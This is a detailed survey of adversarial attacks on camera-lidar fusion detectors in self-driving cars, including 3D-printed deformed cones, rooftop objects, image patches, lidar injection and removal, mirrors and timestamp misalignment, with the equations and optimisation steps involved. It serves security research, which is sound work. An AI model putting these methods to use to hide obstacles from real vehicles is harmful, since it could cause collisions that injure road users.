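Researchers have designed two kinds of object to mislead the camera and the lidar together. One kind stands in the road as an obstacle for the self-driving car to hit. The other sits on the roof of another car and hides that car from the self-driving car.

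### Why shape affects both sensors

For their 2021 attack, MSF-ADV, Cao, Wang and colleagues chose to change an object's shape, because moving a surface alters both the camera image and the laser returns. A sticker changes the colour of a surface, which has almost no effect on the distance that a lidar measures. False laser points can fool a lidar detector, but when the attack was designed, nobody had shown that they also fool a camera detector. An attacker could combine a sticker with a laser, but would have to keep the two precisely synchronised.

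The geometry is simple. Take a small flat facet of an object, with one corner at v and a unit vector n pointing straight out of it. A lidar at position o fires a beam in direction r and measures the distance

ρ = n · (v − o) / (n · r)

For a matt surface in direct sunlight, the brightness that the camera records is roughly proportional to

I = a × (n · l)

where a is the share of light that the surface reflects and l is the direction towards the sun. A sticker changes a, which does not appear in the formula for ρ. Moving the corner changes v and n, and therefore both ρ and I.

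If two neighbouring corners of a facet are 5 cm apart and one moves outwards by 2 cm, the facet tilts by about 22 degrees. If the sun was at 45 degrees to the facet before the move, the facet becomes 44 per cent darker or 30 per cent brighter, depending on which way it tilts. The lidar points on it shift by up to about 2 cm if the beam hits it head-on. The object's outline also changes slightly in both the image and the point cloud.

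Cao, Wang and colleagues could also have optimised the colour, but they chose not to because odd colours would attract attention and are hard to reproduce accurately.

### How MSF-ADV designs an object

The attack starts with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. The model is a mesh, which is a set of corner points (vertices) joined into triangles. Only the vertices move. With S for the original mesh and S′ for the altered one, the attacker minimises

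E [ L_detect(t(S′)) + λ L_shape(S′, S) ]

E stands for the average over random transformations t, as in expectation over transformation. Here, t turns the object by up to 5 degrees either way and places it 5 to 35 m ahead of the car. Each round of the optimisation has four steps:

1. Software places the mesh in a recorded street scene and works out where the lidar's beams would hit it. It also draws the mesh into the camera image. The known positions of the two sensors on the car ensure that both see the same object in the same place.
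2. The new point cloud goes through the processing that the lidar network expects.
3. The camera and lidar networks process the altered data, and their confidence in the object gives L_detect.
4. The software computes how each vertex affects the total, moves the vertices in the direction that lowers it, and cuts back any movement beyond the limit.

The second step was difficult because many lidar networks don't use the points directly. They divide space into cells and use summaries of each cell, such as how many points it contains or how high the highest one is. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually leaves the count unchanged and provides no gradient. Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with the hard edges of their patch mask, and the solution here is similar. For a cell of length L centred on u_m, a point at u gets the value

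w(u) = ½ × [1 − tanh( μ ( |u − u_m| − L/2 ) )]

This value is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside it, and it changes smoothly at the boundary. The product of the values for the three dimensions replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a point is in the cell. Adding these products over all points gives the cell's point count, and the height and reflected-intensity features use the same products.

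Linear interpolation between the centres of neighbouring cells is also smooth but much less accurate. Take a cell one unit wide and a point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 units from its centre along the three axes. The point is inside the cell, so the value should be 1, but interpolation gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The tanh formula with μ = 100 gives almost exactly 1. In a test on 20 scenes, the attack succeeded every time with μ = 100, 75 per cent of the time with μ = 10 and 60 per cent with μ = 1,000. A low μ makes the approximation inaccurate, while a high one probably makes the boundary so abrupt that few points contribute a useful gradient.

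The hard-coded fusion rules in Apollo and Autoware.AI have no gradient either, so L_detect is the sum of the camera and lidar networks' confidence values. Once both values are low enough, neither network reports the object, and the rules have no detections of it to combine. Against a network that fuses features, the attacker would instead minimise the confidence of the network's single output, but Cao and colleagues left that test to future work.

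To keep the object inconspicuous, no vertex may move more than 2 cm along any axis. L_shape penalises differences in how neighbouring vertices move, which keeps the surface smooth enough to print. It also stops the object from extending below the road. Vertices moved 3.3 to 3.5 cm on average. A vertex that moves 2 cm along all three axes ends up 3.46 cm away, so the optimisation pushed almost every vertex to its limit. The success rate for a traffic cone fell from 100 per cent to 93 per cent with a 1 cm limit and to 76 per cent with a 0.5 cm limit.

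### Results in recorded street scenes

The researchers tested three types of object against combinations of two Apollo lidar networks and two camera networks, one from Apollo and one from Autoware.AI. For each type, they chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the detectors always found the normal version. They placed the object 7 m ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph, and counted an attack as successful only if both the lidar and camera networks missed it.

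| Object | Width, depth, height | Sensor combinations tested | Missed by both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 m | 2 | 100% |
| Bench | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.5 m | 2 | 100% |
| Toy car that a child can sit in | 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.6 m | 4 | 91–97% |

These objects resemble the hypothetical one in the previous section that makes both sensors fail together 90 per cent of the time.

Random changes of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes. The vertices moved by little more than the KITTI scanner's measurement error of about 2 cm, so the result depends on the combination of changes rather than their size. A search without gradients hid the cone in only 9 per cent of scenes, although it tried twice as many versions of the object as MSF-ADV.

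A cone also has to remain undetected as the car approaches. Cao and colleagues tested it at random positions from 5 to 35 m ahead, within 10 cm of the centre of the lane. Both networks missed it more than 95 per cent of the time in each distance range. Without the random transformations during training, the miss rate was about 80 per cent.

MSF-ADV is a white-box attack, but an object made for one combination of camera and lidar networks also worked on another about 75 per cent of the time. This average, measured with the toy car, probably overstates how easily the attack transfers. The four combinations share networks, so in two thirds of the possible transfers either the camera network or the lidar network stays the same. Even when both change, the two lidar networks are versions of the same company's software.

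The researchers showed 105 drivers rendered street scenes to find out whether people would notice the altered cone. About 60 per cent accepted it as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as accepted the normal one. Fewer accepted cones with ordinary damage. Since about 40 per cent rejected even the normal cone, the rendering probably looked wrong to many drivers, and the study cannot establish how suspicious a printed cone would look at the roadside.

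### Printed objects and simulated collisions

For the first physical test, Cao and colleagues printed an altered cube with sides of 75 cm and drove around it in a vehicle with a 64-beam lidar. The older of the two Apollo lidar networks missed the cube in 107 of 108 scans. The same network found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The 99 per cent figure in the paper's summary therefore comes from testing the cube against one lidar network. The test did not include a camera because the team lost access to the vehicle before it could test both sensors.

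They tested both in a laboratory instead, with a miniature road and a traffic cone at a scale of 1:6.67. A phone camera and a 16-beam lidar recorded the cone at 20 positions, and software scaled the point clouds up to full size. Both networks missed the cone at 18 of the 20 positions with the newer lidar network, for which the researchers had designed it, and at 17 with the older one. The paper reports these results as 90 and 85 per cent. But the detectors also missed the normal cone at one position with the newer network and at four with the older one. At the positions where they found the normal cone, the attack succeeded at 18 of 19 with the newer network and 14 of 16 with the older one.

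All of these positions are at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors, where the detectors found the normal cone most reliably. At 25 mph, a car needs to detect the cone at twice that distance. The miniature test therefore confirms that the effect persists with a printed object and real sensors at close range, but the evidence for longer distances is digital.

Ordinary cones are light, but Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill one with granite or metal to make it weigh over 100 kg, or hide nails or broken glass behind it. To test whether a car would hit the altered cone, they put it on a single-lane road in the LGSVL driving simulator and had Apollo drive towards it at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in time in all 100 runs with a normal cone. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame.

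This test connects the attack to the rest of the driving software, including the parts that plan a path and control the brakes. The 100 runs used the same road, speed and cone and differed only in small timing effects, so they are much less varied than their number suggests. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with a full-size car because of cost and safety.

### Objects on the roof of a car

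An object on a car's roof has to make the detector miss the whole car, even though both sensors still receive normal data from the rest of it. Two groups studied this in 2021. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues attacked MMF, a feature-level fusion network that detects objects in bird's-eye view. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues attacked the cascaded network Frustum-PointNet and the feature-level network EPNet.

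Both groups began with a ball-shaped mesh of 162 vertices and optimised its colour as well as its shape. Each object was universal, so the same one had to work on every car in a dataset, whereas MSF-ADV fits its object to a particular road that the attacker has recorded beforehand. The rooftop objects were much bulkier than a slightly dented cone. Abdelfattah and colleagues limited theirs to a box with sides of 80 cm for the cascaded network, or 1.2 m wide and long for EPNet, and Tu and colleagues allowed a width of up to 1.6 m.

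The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the networks missed once the object was on the roof. A car counted as detected only if the predicted box had an IoU above 0.7 with the true box. XENITH is a larger collection of daytime recordings from North American cities.

| Object optimised against | MMF on KITTI | MMF on XENITH | Frustum-PointNet on KITTI | EPNet on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
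| Neither sensor | 5.7% | 5.1% | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Lidar only | 8.0% | 9.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Camera only | 26.1% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Both | 32.8% | 43.2% | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The first row is the control, in which the object was a random mesh for MMF and a plain grey ball for the other two networks. Subtracting it shows more fairly what the optimisation achieved. On Frustum-PointNet, the gain is 31 percentage points instead of 56, because the plain ball made the network miss nearly a quarter of the cars. Abdelfattah and colleagues explain that the network was trained on frustums that closely enclose a single car, so its training data included few objects on top of cars.

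"Missed" is also too strong a word for some of these cases. Frustum-PointNet outputs one box for every frustum it receives, and it still found most cars when a smaller overlap with the true box counted as a detection. Some of its 55.6 per cent are therefore boxes with the wrong size or position, which a car might still brake for. A companion paper by the same team, *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021), reports that a rooftop object reduced this network's ability to detect a car by nearly 73 per cent. That figure probably refers to average precision, which also takes false detections into account and fell by a similar proportion in the first paper.

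On all three networks, most of the effect came through the camera. Tu and colleagues compared MMF with a detector that used lidar alone. On KITTI, an object optimised against the lidar hid 31.9 per cent of cars from the lidar-only detector but only 8.0 per cent from the fused one, so adding a camera protected against an attack on the lidar. An object optimised against both sensors hid 32.8 per cent from the fused detector. On XENITH, it hid 43.2 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for the attack on lidar alone. The fused detector was therefore easier to deceive than the lidar-only one on this larger dataset, because the attacker could also target the camera, which was weaker.

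The rooftop objects sometimes caused false vehicle detections as well as hiding real vehicles. On XENITH, 11.8 per cent of attacks produced at least one false detection, compared with 4.2 per cent for random objects, and some of these false vehicles were far behind the real one. MMF attaches image features to lidar points by projecting the points into the image. A point far beyond the car can land on or right next to the rooftop object's pixels and receive the object's features. Each image feature also draws on the surrounding pixels, so the object influences an area larger than itself. Timing adds to the problem because a lidar collects its points while it rotates, whereas a camera records the whole image at once, so on a moving car many points land a few pixels away from where they belong.

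An object that works on every car in one dataset may still fail on different hardware. The object that Tu and colleagues optimised on KITTI hid only 14.2 per cent of the cars in XENITH, and the one they optimised on XENITH hid 12.6 per cent of the cars in KITTI. Both groups also inserted their objects digitally rather than building them.

### Attacking radar as well

A majority vote among three sensors fails if an attacker misleads two of them. Cao and colleagues suggest that adding radar might make their attack harder, but they note that an object's shape also affects radar echoes.

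Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, describe their work as the first to attack a system that combines camera, lidar and radar. They use a single type of object against all three sensors at once, and say it is cheap and easy to make. In experiments on a real autonomous-vehicle testbed, two small objects were enough to hide a target vehicle continuously from the perception system. This is stronger physical evidence than the digital rooftop studies provide, and it weakens the hope that adding another kind of sensor restores the first premise. The result comes from one testbed, so it is uncertain how far it extends to other radars and fusion methods.

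### Objects that also affect past frames

MSF-ADV and the rooftop studies optimised their objects for one frame at a time, but many current detectors also use data from earlier frames. BEVFusion combines the latest lidar scan with nine earlier ones, and DeepInteraction, another feature-level fusion network, uses ten. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, carries information from its bird's-eye-view grid from one frame to the next. Earlier frames could let these detectors find an object that they would miss using the current frame alone.

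Those frames show the object from other positions. If a car travels at 10 m/s and its lidar completes 20 scans a second, the nine earlier scans cover 4.5 m of driving. A cone that is now 6.5 m ahead was 11 m ahead in the oldest scan, where the laser beams hit different parts of it.

*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes these earlier observations in the attack. It uses 2D Gaussian splatting to build the object from about 16,000 tiny flat discs, each with its own position, orientation, colour and opacity. The software produces both the camera images and the lidar points from the same discs. For each earlier scan, it keeps the object fixed in the street and recalculates the lidar points from the sensor's position at that time. It also adds 2 cm of random distance noise, drops some points, and removes background points that the object would have blocked.

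The optimisation begins with colour, using gradients from the target network. For the two fusion networks, it then changes the shape by moving the centre μ of each disc along its normal n:

μ′ = μ + a ω n

Here, a sets the size of the deformation, and ω, between 0 and 1, confines it to one part of the cone. No centre may move more than 10 cm. Some steps between the shape and the network's output have no useful gradient, so Cui and colleagues tried 12 deformations and kept one that worked well on a separate set of scenes.

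They tested the result by inserting a traffic cone 6.5 m ahead of the car in nuScenes recordings. To be included, a position had to be one at which all three networks recognised the normal cone with a confidence of at least 0.3. An attack succeeded if it brought the confidence below 0.3. For comparison, they adapted MSF-ADV to the same networks:

| Attack | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction | BEVFormer |
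|---|---|---|---|
| MSF-ADV as adapted, shape only | 3.01% | 72.54% | 41.90% |
| AdvMTO, colour only | 22.89% | 100% | 85.47% |
| AdvMTO, shape only | 60.24% | 33.80% | not tested |
| AdvMTO, colour and shape | 80.72% | 100% | not tested |

The adapted MSF-ADV attack worked on BEVFusion at 5 of 166 positions, and the combined AdvMTO attack worked at 134. The difference is too large to be chance, but it does not show that MSF-ADV as Cao and colleagues designed it would fail on BEVFusion. The original fits an object to one road, while the adaptation had to find one shape for all scenes. Cui and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method was better. However, they let each vertex in the adapted version move up to 20 cm along each axis, ten times the original limit, so tight limits on shape did not cause its poor result.

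On DeepInteraction, the adapted MSF-ADV did much better than AdvMTO's shape-only attack, so neither way of changing the shape is better in general. The table does show that an attack on shape can work very well on one fusion network and hardly at all on another. Success against Apollo's separate detectors is therefore weak evidence of how the same attack would do against a network that fuses features.

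The 80.72 per cent also depends on the threshold. BEVFusion's average confidence was already low for the normal cone, at 0.44, and the attack lowered it to 0.18. In a separate test with a cone optimised for several viewing angles, BEVFusion's average confidence rose as the car approached, from 0.17 at 10 m to 0.29 at 6.5 m and 0.35 at 5 m, but the car would have less time to brake at the shorter distances.

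When Cui and colleagues added the cone only to the latest lidar scan, BEVFusion's average confidence in the normal cone was 0.33. It rose to 0.44 when they added properly calculated points to all the scans, while confidence in the altered cone barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.18. A test that leaves out the earlier scans therefore underestimates how well the network detects a normal cone, and so how much the attack lowers its confidence. Copying the latest points into all the earlier scans, as a shortcut, gave the attack a success rate of 59 per cent instead of 82.

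Altered earlier images made the attack on BEVFormer more successful. With the same current image, the attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the earlier images showed the normal cone and 86 per cent when they showed the altered one. Past frames can therefore help a detector resist a brief attack, but an object that stays in the road appears in those frames too.

All of these results come from digital tests in which the attacker has full access to each network. Cui and colleagues used one traffic cone design, altered only the front camera's images, and made a separate version of the cone for each network. They have not printed the cone, and they leave tests with real cameras and lidars to future work.

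### Altering one sensor at a time

An object that changes the data from two sensors might need only one of them to succeed. To find out, Cui and colleagues took the finished cones and mixed the data. In one condition, the network received images of the altered cone together with lidar points from the normal cone. In another, it received the reverse. They did not optimise the cones again, so the differences come only from which sensor received the altered data. The table gives the average confidence and the share of attacks that succeeded:

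| Altered data | BEVFusion, confidence | BEVFusion, success | DeepInteraction, confidence | DeepInteraction, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | – | 0.54 | – |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 24% | 0.05 | 100% |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 64% | 0.37 | 28% |
| Both | 0.18 | 82% | 0.02 | 100% |

The lidar mattered more for BEVFusion, and the camera mattered more for DeepInteraction. So although image features were the main weakness of the three fused detectors tested in the rooftop studies, they are not the main weakness of every detector that combines a camera with a lidar.

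An attacker could come close to the camera-only condition in practice by painting a normal cone. The images in this test also include the change in shape, but colour alone had already defeated DeepInteraction at every position. The lidar-only condition isolates a cause but could hardly occur on a road, since a deformed cone would also look deformed to the camera.

Against BEVFusion, altering both the camera and lidar data was clearly more effective than altering either alone. Against DeepInteraction, altering the camera images was enough. The network missed the cone at all 181 positions, even though the latest lidar scan and all ten earlier ones contained normal points from the cone. The first premise therefore held, since the lidar provided correct evidence, but the second failed because the network gave that evidence too little weight.

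## Attacks on one sensor of a fused system

DeepInteraction missed the altered cone despite correct lidar data, but this is only one case, and the attackers had designed the cone to mislead both sensors. Single-sensor attacks test the second premise, that the fusion method gives correct evidence enough weight, on a wider range of detectors. The premise often fails, whether the attacker targets the camera or the lidar.

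### How false features outweigh correct ones

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use a simplified network to explain how this happens. (Cheng also led the 2022 study of patches that shift a whole car in the depth map.) The camera branch outputs two features, a₁ and a₂, and the lidar branch outputs three, b₁ to b₃. The next layer computes each fused feature as a weighted sum of all five:

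cᵢ = wᵢ₁a₁ + wᵢ₂a₂ + wᵢ₃b₁ + wᵢ₄b₂ + wᵢ₅b₃

If a patch changes a₁ by Δ, each fused feature cᵢ changes by wᵢ₁Δ. The lidar features are still correct, but every fused feature that gives a₁ any weight is now wrong, and the later layers receive only the fused features.

Giving the camera a small weight doesn't necessarily protect a fused system from attacks on the camera. Suppose a network scores an object as 0.2a + 0.8b, where a comes from the camera and b from the lidar, and reports a car if the score exceeds 0.5. For an ordinary car, both features equal 1. If the camera fails and a drops to 0, the score is 0.8 and the network still reports the car. But if a printed pattern pushes a to −2, the score drops to 0.4 and the network misses the car, although b has not changed.

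Ordinary tests can make a fused detector look safer than it is. On the nuScenes driving data, one version of BEVFusion had a mean average precision of 0.333 with cameras alone, 0.576 with lidar alone and 0.664 with both. (This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed and false detections.) Cheng and colleagues found that random noise in the images reduced the accuracy of fused detectors much less than random noise in the point cloud. Both results suggest that the camera matters less than lidar when information is missing or random. They don't measure the effect of an attacker, who chooses the camera information that misleads the network most.

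The design of the fusion step also affects whether an attack works. If the simplified network passed on only a₂ from the camera, an attack on a₁ would have no effect. Different detectors may therefore be vulnerable in different parts of the image, so the attack begins with a search for those parts.

### Finding the sensitive parts of an image

In the first stage, the attackers cover the whole image x with a disturbance p and let a mask M decide how much of it shows at each point:

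x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × p

M lies between 0 and 1 and has a separate value for each block of two by two pixels. The lidar data stay unaltered. The software then adjusts p and M together to minimise

(mean squared confidence in the detected objects) + λ × (mean of M²)

Because the first term favours a strong disturbance everywhere and the second favours none, balancing them produces a mask that is high only where the disturbance most lowers the detector's confidence. A heat map of the mask shows which regions an attacker should use. These can differ from the regions the detector normally relies on, because a stretch of empty road may contribute little to finding a pedestrian and still be a good place for a patch.

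Cheng and colleagues ran this search on six detectors that combine cameras with lidar. They called a detector object-sensitive if the mask was on average more than three times as strong on objects as elsewhere, and globally sensitive otherwise. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting were object-sensitive. BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU, which were developed separately despite their shared name, were globally sensitive.

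The likely cause is the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion detectors use a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image, while at least three of the other four use a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. They report only the heat map for this version, so it is uncertain how much better it would resist a real patch.

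### A patch on the road and a patch on a car

The second stage produces a printable patch. To attack the whole scene, the attackers place the patch on the road and lower the confidence in every object nearby. To attack one object, they attach the patch to it and lower the confidence in that object alone. In both cases, the software uses expectation over transformation to simulate the camera's view of the flat print.

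The road test used a nuScenes recording of a car waiting at a traffic light. The patch measured 2 by 2.5 m and lay 7 m ahead of the car. Cheng and colleagues optimised it on the first 245 frames and tested it on the other 245, which showed different traffic and pedestrians. In the object test, a 1 by 1 m patch covered about one ninth of the rear of a vehicle ahead, and they again used half of the recording for testing. They added both patches digitally.

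| Detector | Mean average precision, without → with road patch | Confidence in the target vehicle, without → with its patch |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
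| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The road patch worked only on the two globally sensitive detectors, as expected from the heat maps, and left the other four fused detectors practically unaffected. It seriously degraded detection on those two, particularly of pedestrians, whose average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.24 on BEVFusion-PKU and to 0.34 on BEVFusion-MIT. The drop from 0.824 to 0.353 in the paper's abstract is for the more affected of the two.

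The patch on the vehicle worked on all six detectors, lowering average confidence in the vehicle below 0.3, the researchers' minimum for accepting a detection. The lidar still recorded the vehicle correctly, and confidence in other objects hardly changed. The lidar weakened the attack slightly, since the fused detectors lost 79 per cent of their confidence on average, compared with 90 per cent for the camera-only BEVFormer. The evidence comes from one junction and one target vehicle, and the frames within each recording are similar, so the exact figures could be quite different elsewhere.

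Only 24 per cent of attacks on BEVFusion succeeded in Cui and colleagues' camera-only test, but the cone they used was optimised for both sensors. A pattern designed for the camera alone can evidently be more effective.

Both kinds of patch become less effective with distance, as in attacks on depth networks. A larger road patch of 3 by 5 m cut BEVFusion-PKU's mean average precision by 59 to 71 per cent at 7 to 9 m, by 9 per cent at 9.5 m and by almost nothing at 10 m. In a simulator, the 1 by 1 m vehicle patch still lowered DeepInteraction's confidence from 0.66 to 0.15 at 15 m, but a 0.5 by 0.5 m patch had almost no effect at that distance.

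### Printed patch, borrowed lidar data

For the physical test, the researchers printed the road patch designed for BEVFusion-PKU and asked three people to stand where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes recording. They photographed the scene with a phone on a tripod, then replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames with their photographs. The lidar data and the other camera views came from the original recording.

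The control suggests that this mismatch does not cause errors by itself. Average detection confidence for the pedestrians was 0.673 with the original images and 0.672 with the new photographs. With the patch on the ground, it fell to 0.217. In a repeat test in morning light, it fell from 0.663 to 0.253. The test shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, and that correct lidar points from pedestrians in almost the same positions do not prevent the drop in confidence. It does not show how a moving car with its own synchronised camera and lidar would respond.

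The attack also requires full knowledge of the fusion network. Cheng and colleagues did not test it on late fusion, which Apollo and Autoware.AI use. In late fusion, a patch affects only the camera detector's output, and the result depends on how much weight the fusion rules give each detector. Cheng and colleagues attribute the earlier success of lidar attacks on Apollo to the greater weight it gives lidar.

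### Adding and removing lidar points

In an injection attack, the attacker sends light that the lidar records as echoes of its own pulses, which adds points to the scan where there is no surface. Enough of these points in the right arrangement can imitate a car. In a removal attack, interference keeps the sensor from recording the echoes from a real object, shifts the points far from the object, or makes the echoes look like noise that the sensor's filter discards. The detector then receives few or no points from the object.

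Both attacks alter the data before any neural network processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which network the car uses, but usually does need to know the lidar model.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues misled a lidar detector with injected points in 2019. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) summarise in *ATLAS* how quickly this capability has grown. Sun, Cao and colleagues demonstrated an attack with 140 points in 2020. In 2023, Jin, Ji and colleagues injected up to 4,200 points in *PLA-LiDAR*, with false-detection rates of 51 to 98 per cent on two older detectors. Other teams showed that year that they could remove real vehicles from a scan.

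*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, used electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. Wiring inside the lidar acts as an antenna and picks up the interference, which the electronics treat as a measurement. The attack injected more than 16,000 false points into one model, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the best laser attack on it at the same rotation speed. Across five commercial lidars, it also caused distance errors of up to 10 cm, removed points and, on some models, triggered the fault protection, which shut the lidar down until someone restarted it. It could hide an object from 5 m away without precise aiming. A shutdown is probably the easiest of these effects for a car to detect.

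The other study, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, looked at vehicles at high speed and long distance. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking, and that an attack on a 20-degree sector could remove all of a vehicle's points from the scan.

Qingzhao Zhang, Luo and colleagues are more cautious about what an attacker can do on a road. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, they note that an attacker can place only a limited number of lidar points over a limited angle, and that newer lidars have protections. They think it remains difficult to place a convincing false object within 5 m of a car with a modern sensor and a robust detector. They also stress that a false lidar reading matters only if it dominates the fusion step.

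### Mirrors

An attacker can also redirect the lidar's own light. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary flat mirrors, which need neither electronics nor a custom shape. A mirror placed in front of a traffic cone sends the beams off in another direction, so the cone produces no echo. At another angle, the beams reach a second object and return by the same route. The lidar assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it records the object behind the mirror, at a distance of

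d = (lidar to mirror) + (mirror to object)

If the mirror is 8 m away and the object is 4 m from the mirror, the scan shows an obstacle 12 m away in the direction of the mirror.

Yahia and colleagues tested this mirror attack outdoors on a vehicle running Autoware. The false points caused the software to detect objects that were not there and trigger emergency braking. They describe it as a lidar attack, but a mirror also reflects visible light. A camera facing the mirror could record the reflected object in the same direction as the lidar does, so the image would not necessarily conflict with the scan.

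### How current detectors respond to altered scans

Most early lidar attacks targeted detectors that have since been superseded. ATLAS is a benchmark for testing newer ones. Zhang and colleagues built it from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars, by producing twelve altered versions of 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. They tested eight detectors that use only lidar, including CenterPoint from 2021, and one, LoGoNet, that combines lidar with cameras.

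For injection, the software takes the recorded lidar points of a real vehicle and inserts them into another scene, 15 to 20 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side. For each beam, it calculates which points the false vehicle would block and which real objects would block the false vehicle. The number of points ranges from 100 to 1,000. In half the versions, the false vehicle keeps the same distance from the self-driving car, and in the other half it stays in one place on the road while the car approaches.

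In the removal attack, the software follows a real vehicle and deletes points from a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on the vehicle. The share deleted, taken from Sato and colleagues' measurements, is 100 per cent for a 20-degree sector and 90 per cent for 50 or 60 degrees. At 20 m, a 20-degree sector is about 7 m across, much wider than a car seen from behind. Both attacks alternate with normal data every 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds.

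An injection counts as successful if the detector outputs a box with an IoU of at least 0.7 with the false vehicle's box. A removal counts as successful if no box reaches that overlap with the real vehicle. The injection success rates may understate the danger, because a badly placed box around a false vehicle counts as a failed attack even though the car might brake for it. The removal success rates may exaggerate the danger, because a badly placed box around a real vehicle counts as a successful removal even though the car might still avoid the vehicle.

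| Attack | CenterPoint (lidar only) | LoGoNet (lidar and cameras) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, 10 degrees | 90% | 84% |
| Removal, 20 degrees | 100% | 100% |
| Removal, 40 degrees | 95% | 93% |
| Removal, 60 degrees | 77% | 68% |
| Injection, fixed on the road, 100–200 points | 16% | 20% |
| Injection, fixed on the road, 300–500 points | 30% | 36% |
| Injection, fixed on the road, 500–1,000 points | 32% | 37% |

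At 20 degrees, LoGoNet and CenterPoint both missed the target in 100% of attacked cases, rounded to the nearest per cent. The target was still in the camera images, but LoGoNet uses those images mainly to add detail to cells that contain lidar points and to candidate boxes. Without the points, the image features probably have nothing to improve.

The camera-lidar detector did slightly better than CenterPoint when a tenth of the lidar points remained, but cameras are not the only difference between the two. Earlier lidar scans helped more than the images did. PTT, a lidar-only detector that uses information from 32 frames, missed 50 per cent of targets at 60 degrees.

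Injection gave a similar result. In the hardest setting, LoGoNet detected 37 per cent of the false vehicles and CenterPoint 32 per cent, although the images showed no vehicle there. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet has no explicit step to check the lidar data against the camera image, so a sufficiently convincing shape in the point cloud can be detected as a vehicle even when the image shows none. Other fusion detectors might make better use of the images. An attacker can also place the false points where the camera does detect a car, which the next section covers.

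### When training resembles the attack

Detectors that performed better on normal data tended to resist removal better but accept more false vehicles. MSF, which combines eight frames in its larger version, accepted 54 per cent of false vehicles in the hardest setting, compared with 32 per cent for CenterPoint. The nine detectors' rankings for resisting removal were nearly the reverse of their rankings for resisting false vehicles, with an R² of 0.87. This is weaker evidence than nine independent detectors would provide, because MSF appears in two versions, and both MSF and PTT start from the output of a version of CenterPoint.

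Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training practice, ground-truth sampling, makes networks vulnerable to injected lidar points. Real recordings contain too few examples of many objects, so engineers copy the lidar points of labelled cars and paste them into other training scenes. The pasted cars may stand where another object should have hidden them, but they are still labelled as real. A network trained this way learns to accept a car-shaped group of points as a car even if the rest of the scan makes it implausible, and an injection attack adds almost the same kind of group.

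Another possible explanation is that false vehicles build up in a detector's memory of earlier frames. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers gave the lidar-only detector PHiM a module that predicts which parts of the surroundings are occupied, working before detection and within a single frame. The module made removal less successful. At 60 degrees, for example, missed targets fell from 87 to 82 per cent. But injection became more successful in five of the six settings, by an average of 2.4 percentage points over all six. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors accumulating over time are unlikely to explain this, which leaves the training practice as the better explanation.

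That is an argument by elimination. The researchers do not report retraining a detector without ground-truth sampling, which would test the explanation directly, and the module may have increased acceptance of false vehicles for some other reason. Their attacks are also simulated. The removal rates come from physical measurements, but the researchers acknowledge that the results still need confirmation with real interference.

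### Genuine data from the wrong moment

A sensor can mislead the fusion step even when all its measurements are real. Cameras and lidars record at different rates, so the software pairs an image with the scan whose timestamp is closest. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) attack this pairing in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. If the attacker gives an old lidar scan a recent timestamp, the software combines it with a new image.

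A small delay matters because everything moves relative to the car. At a relative speed of 15 m/s, an object moves 1.5 m in the tenth of a second between two KITTI scans. This applies to parked cars as well if the self-driving car is moving. For a box of length L that is displaced by s along its length,

IoU = (L − s) / (L + s)

If a detector places a 4.5 m long car 1.5 m from its true position along its length, the predicted and true boxes have an IoU of 0.5. KITTI normally requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, so a displacement of 0.8 m is enough for the detection to count as incorrect.

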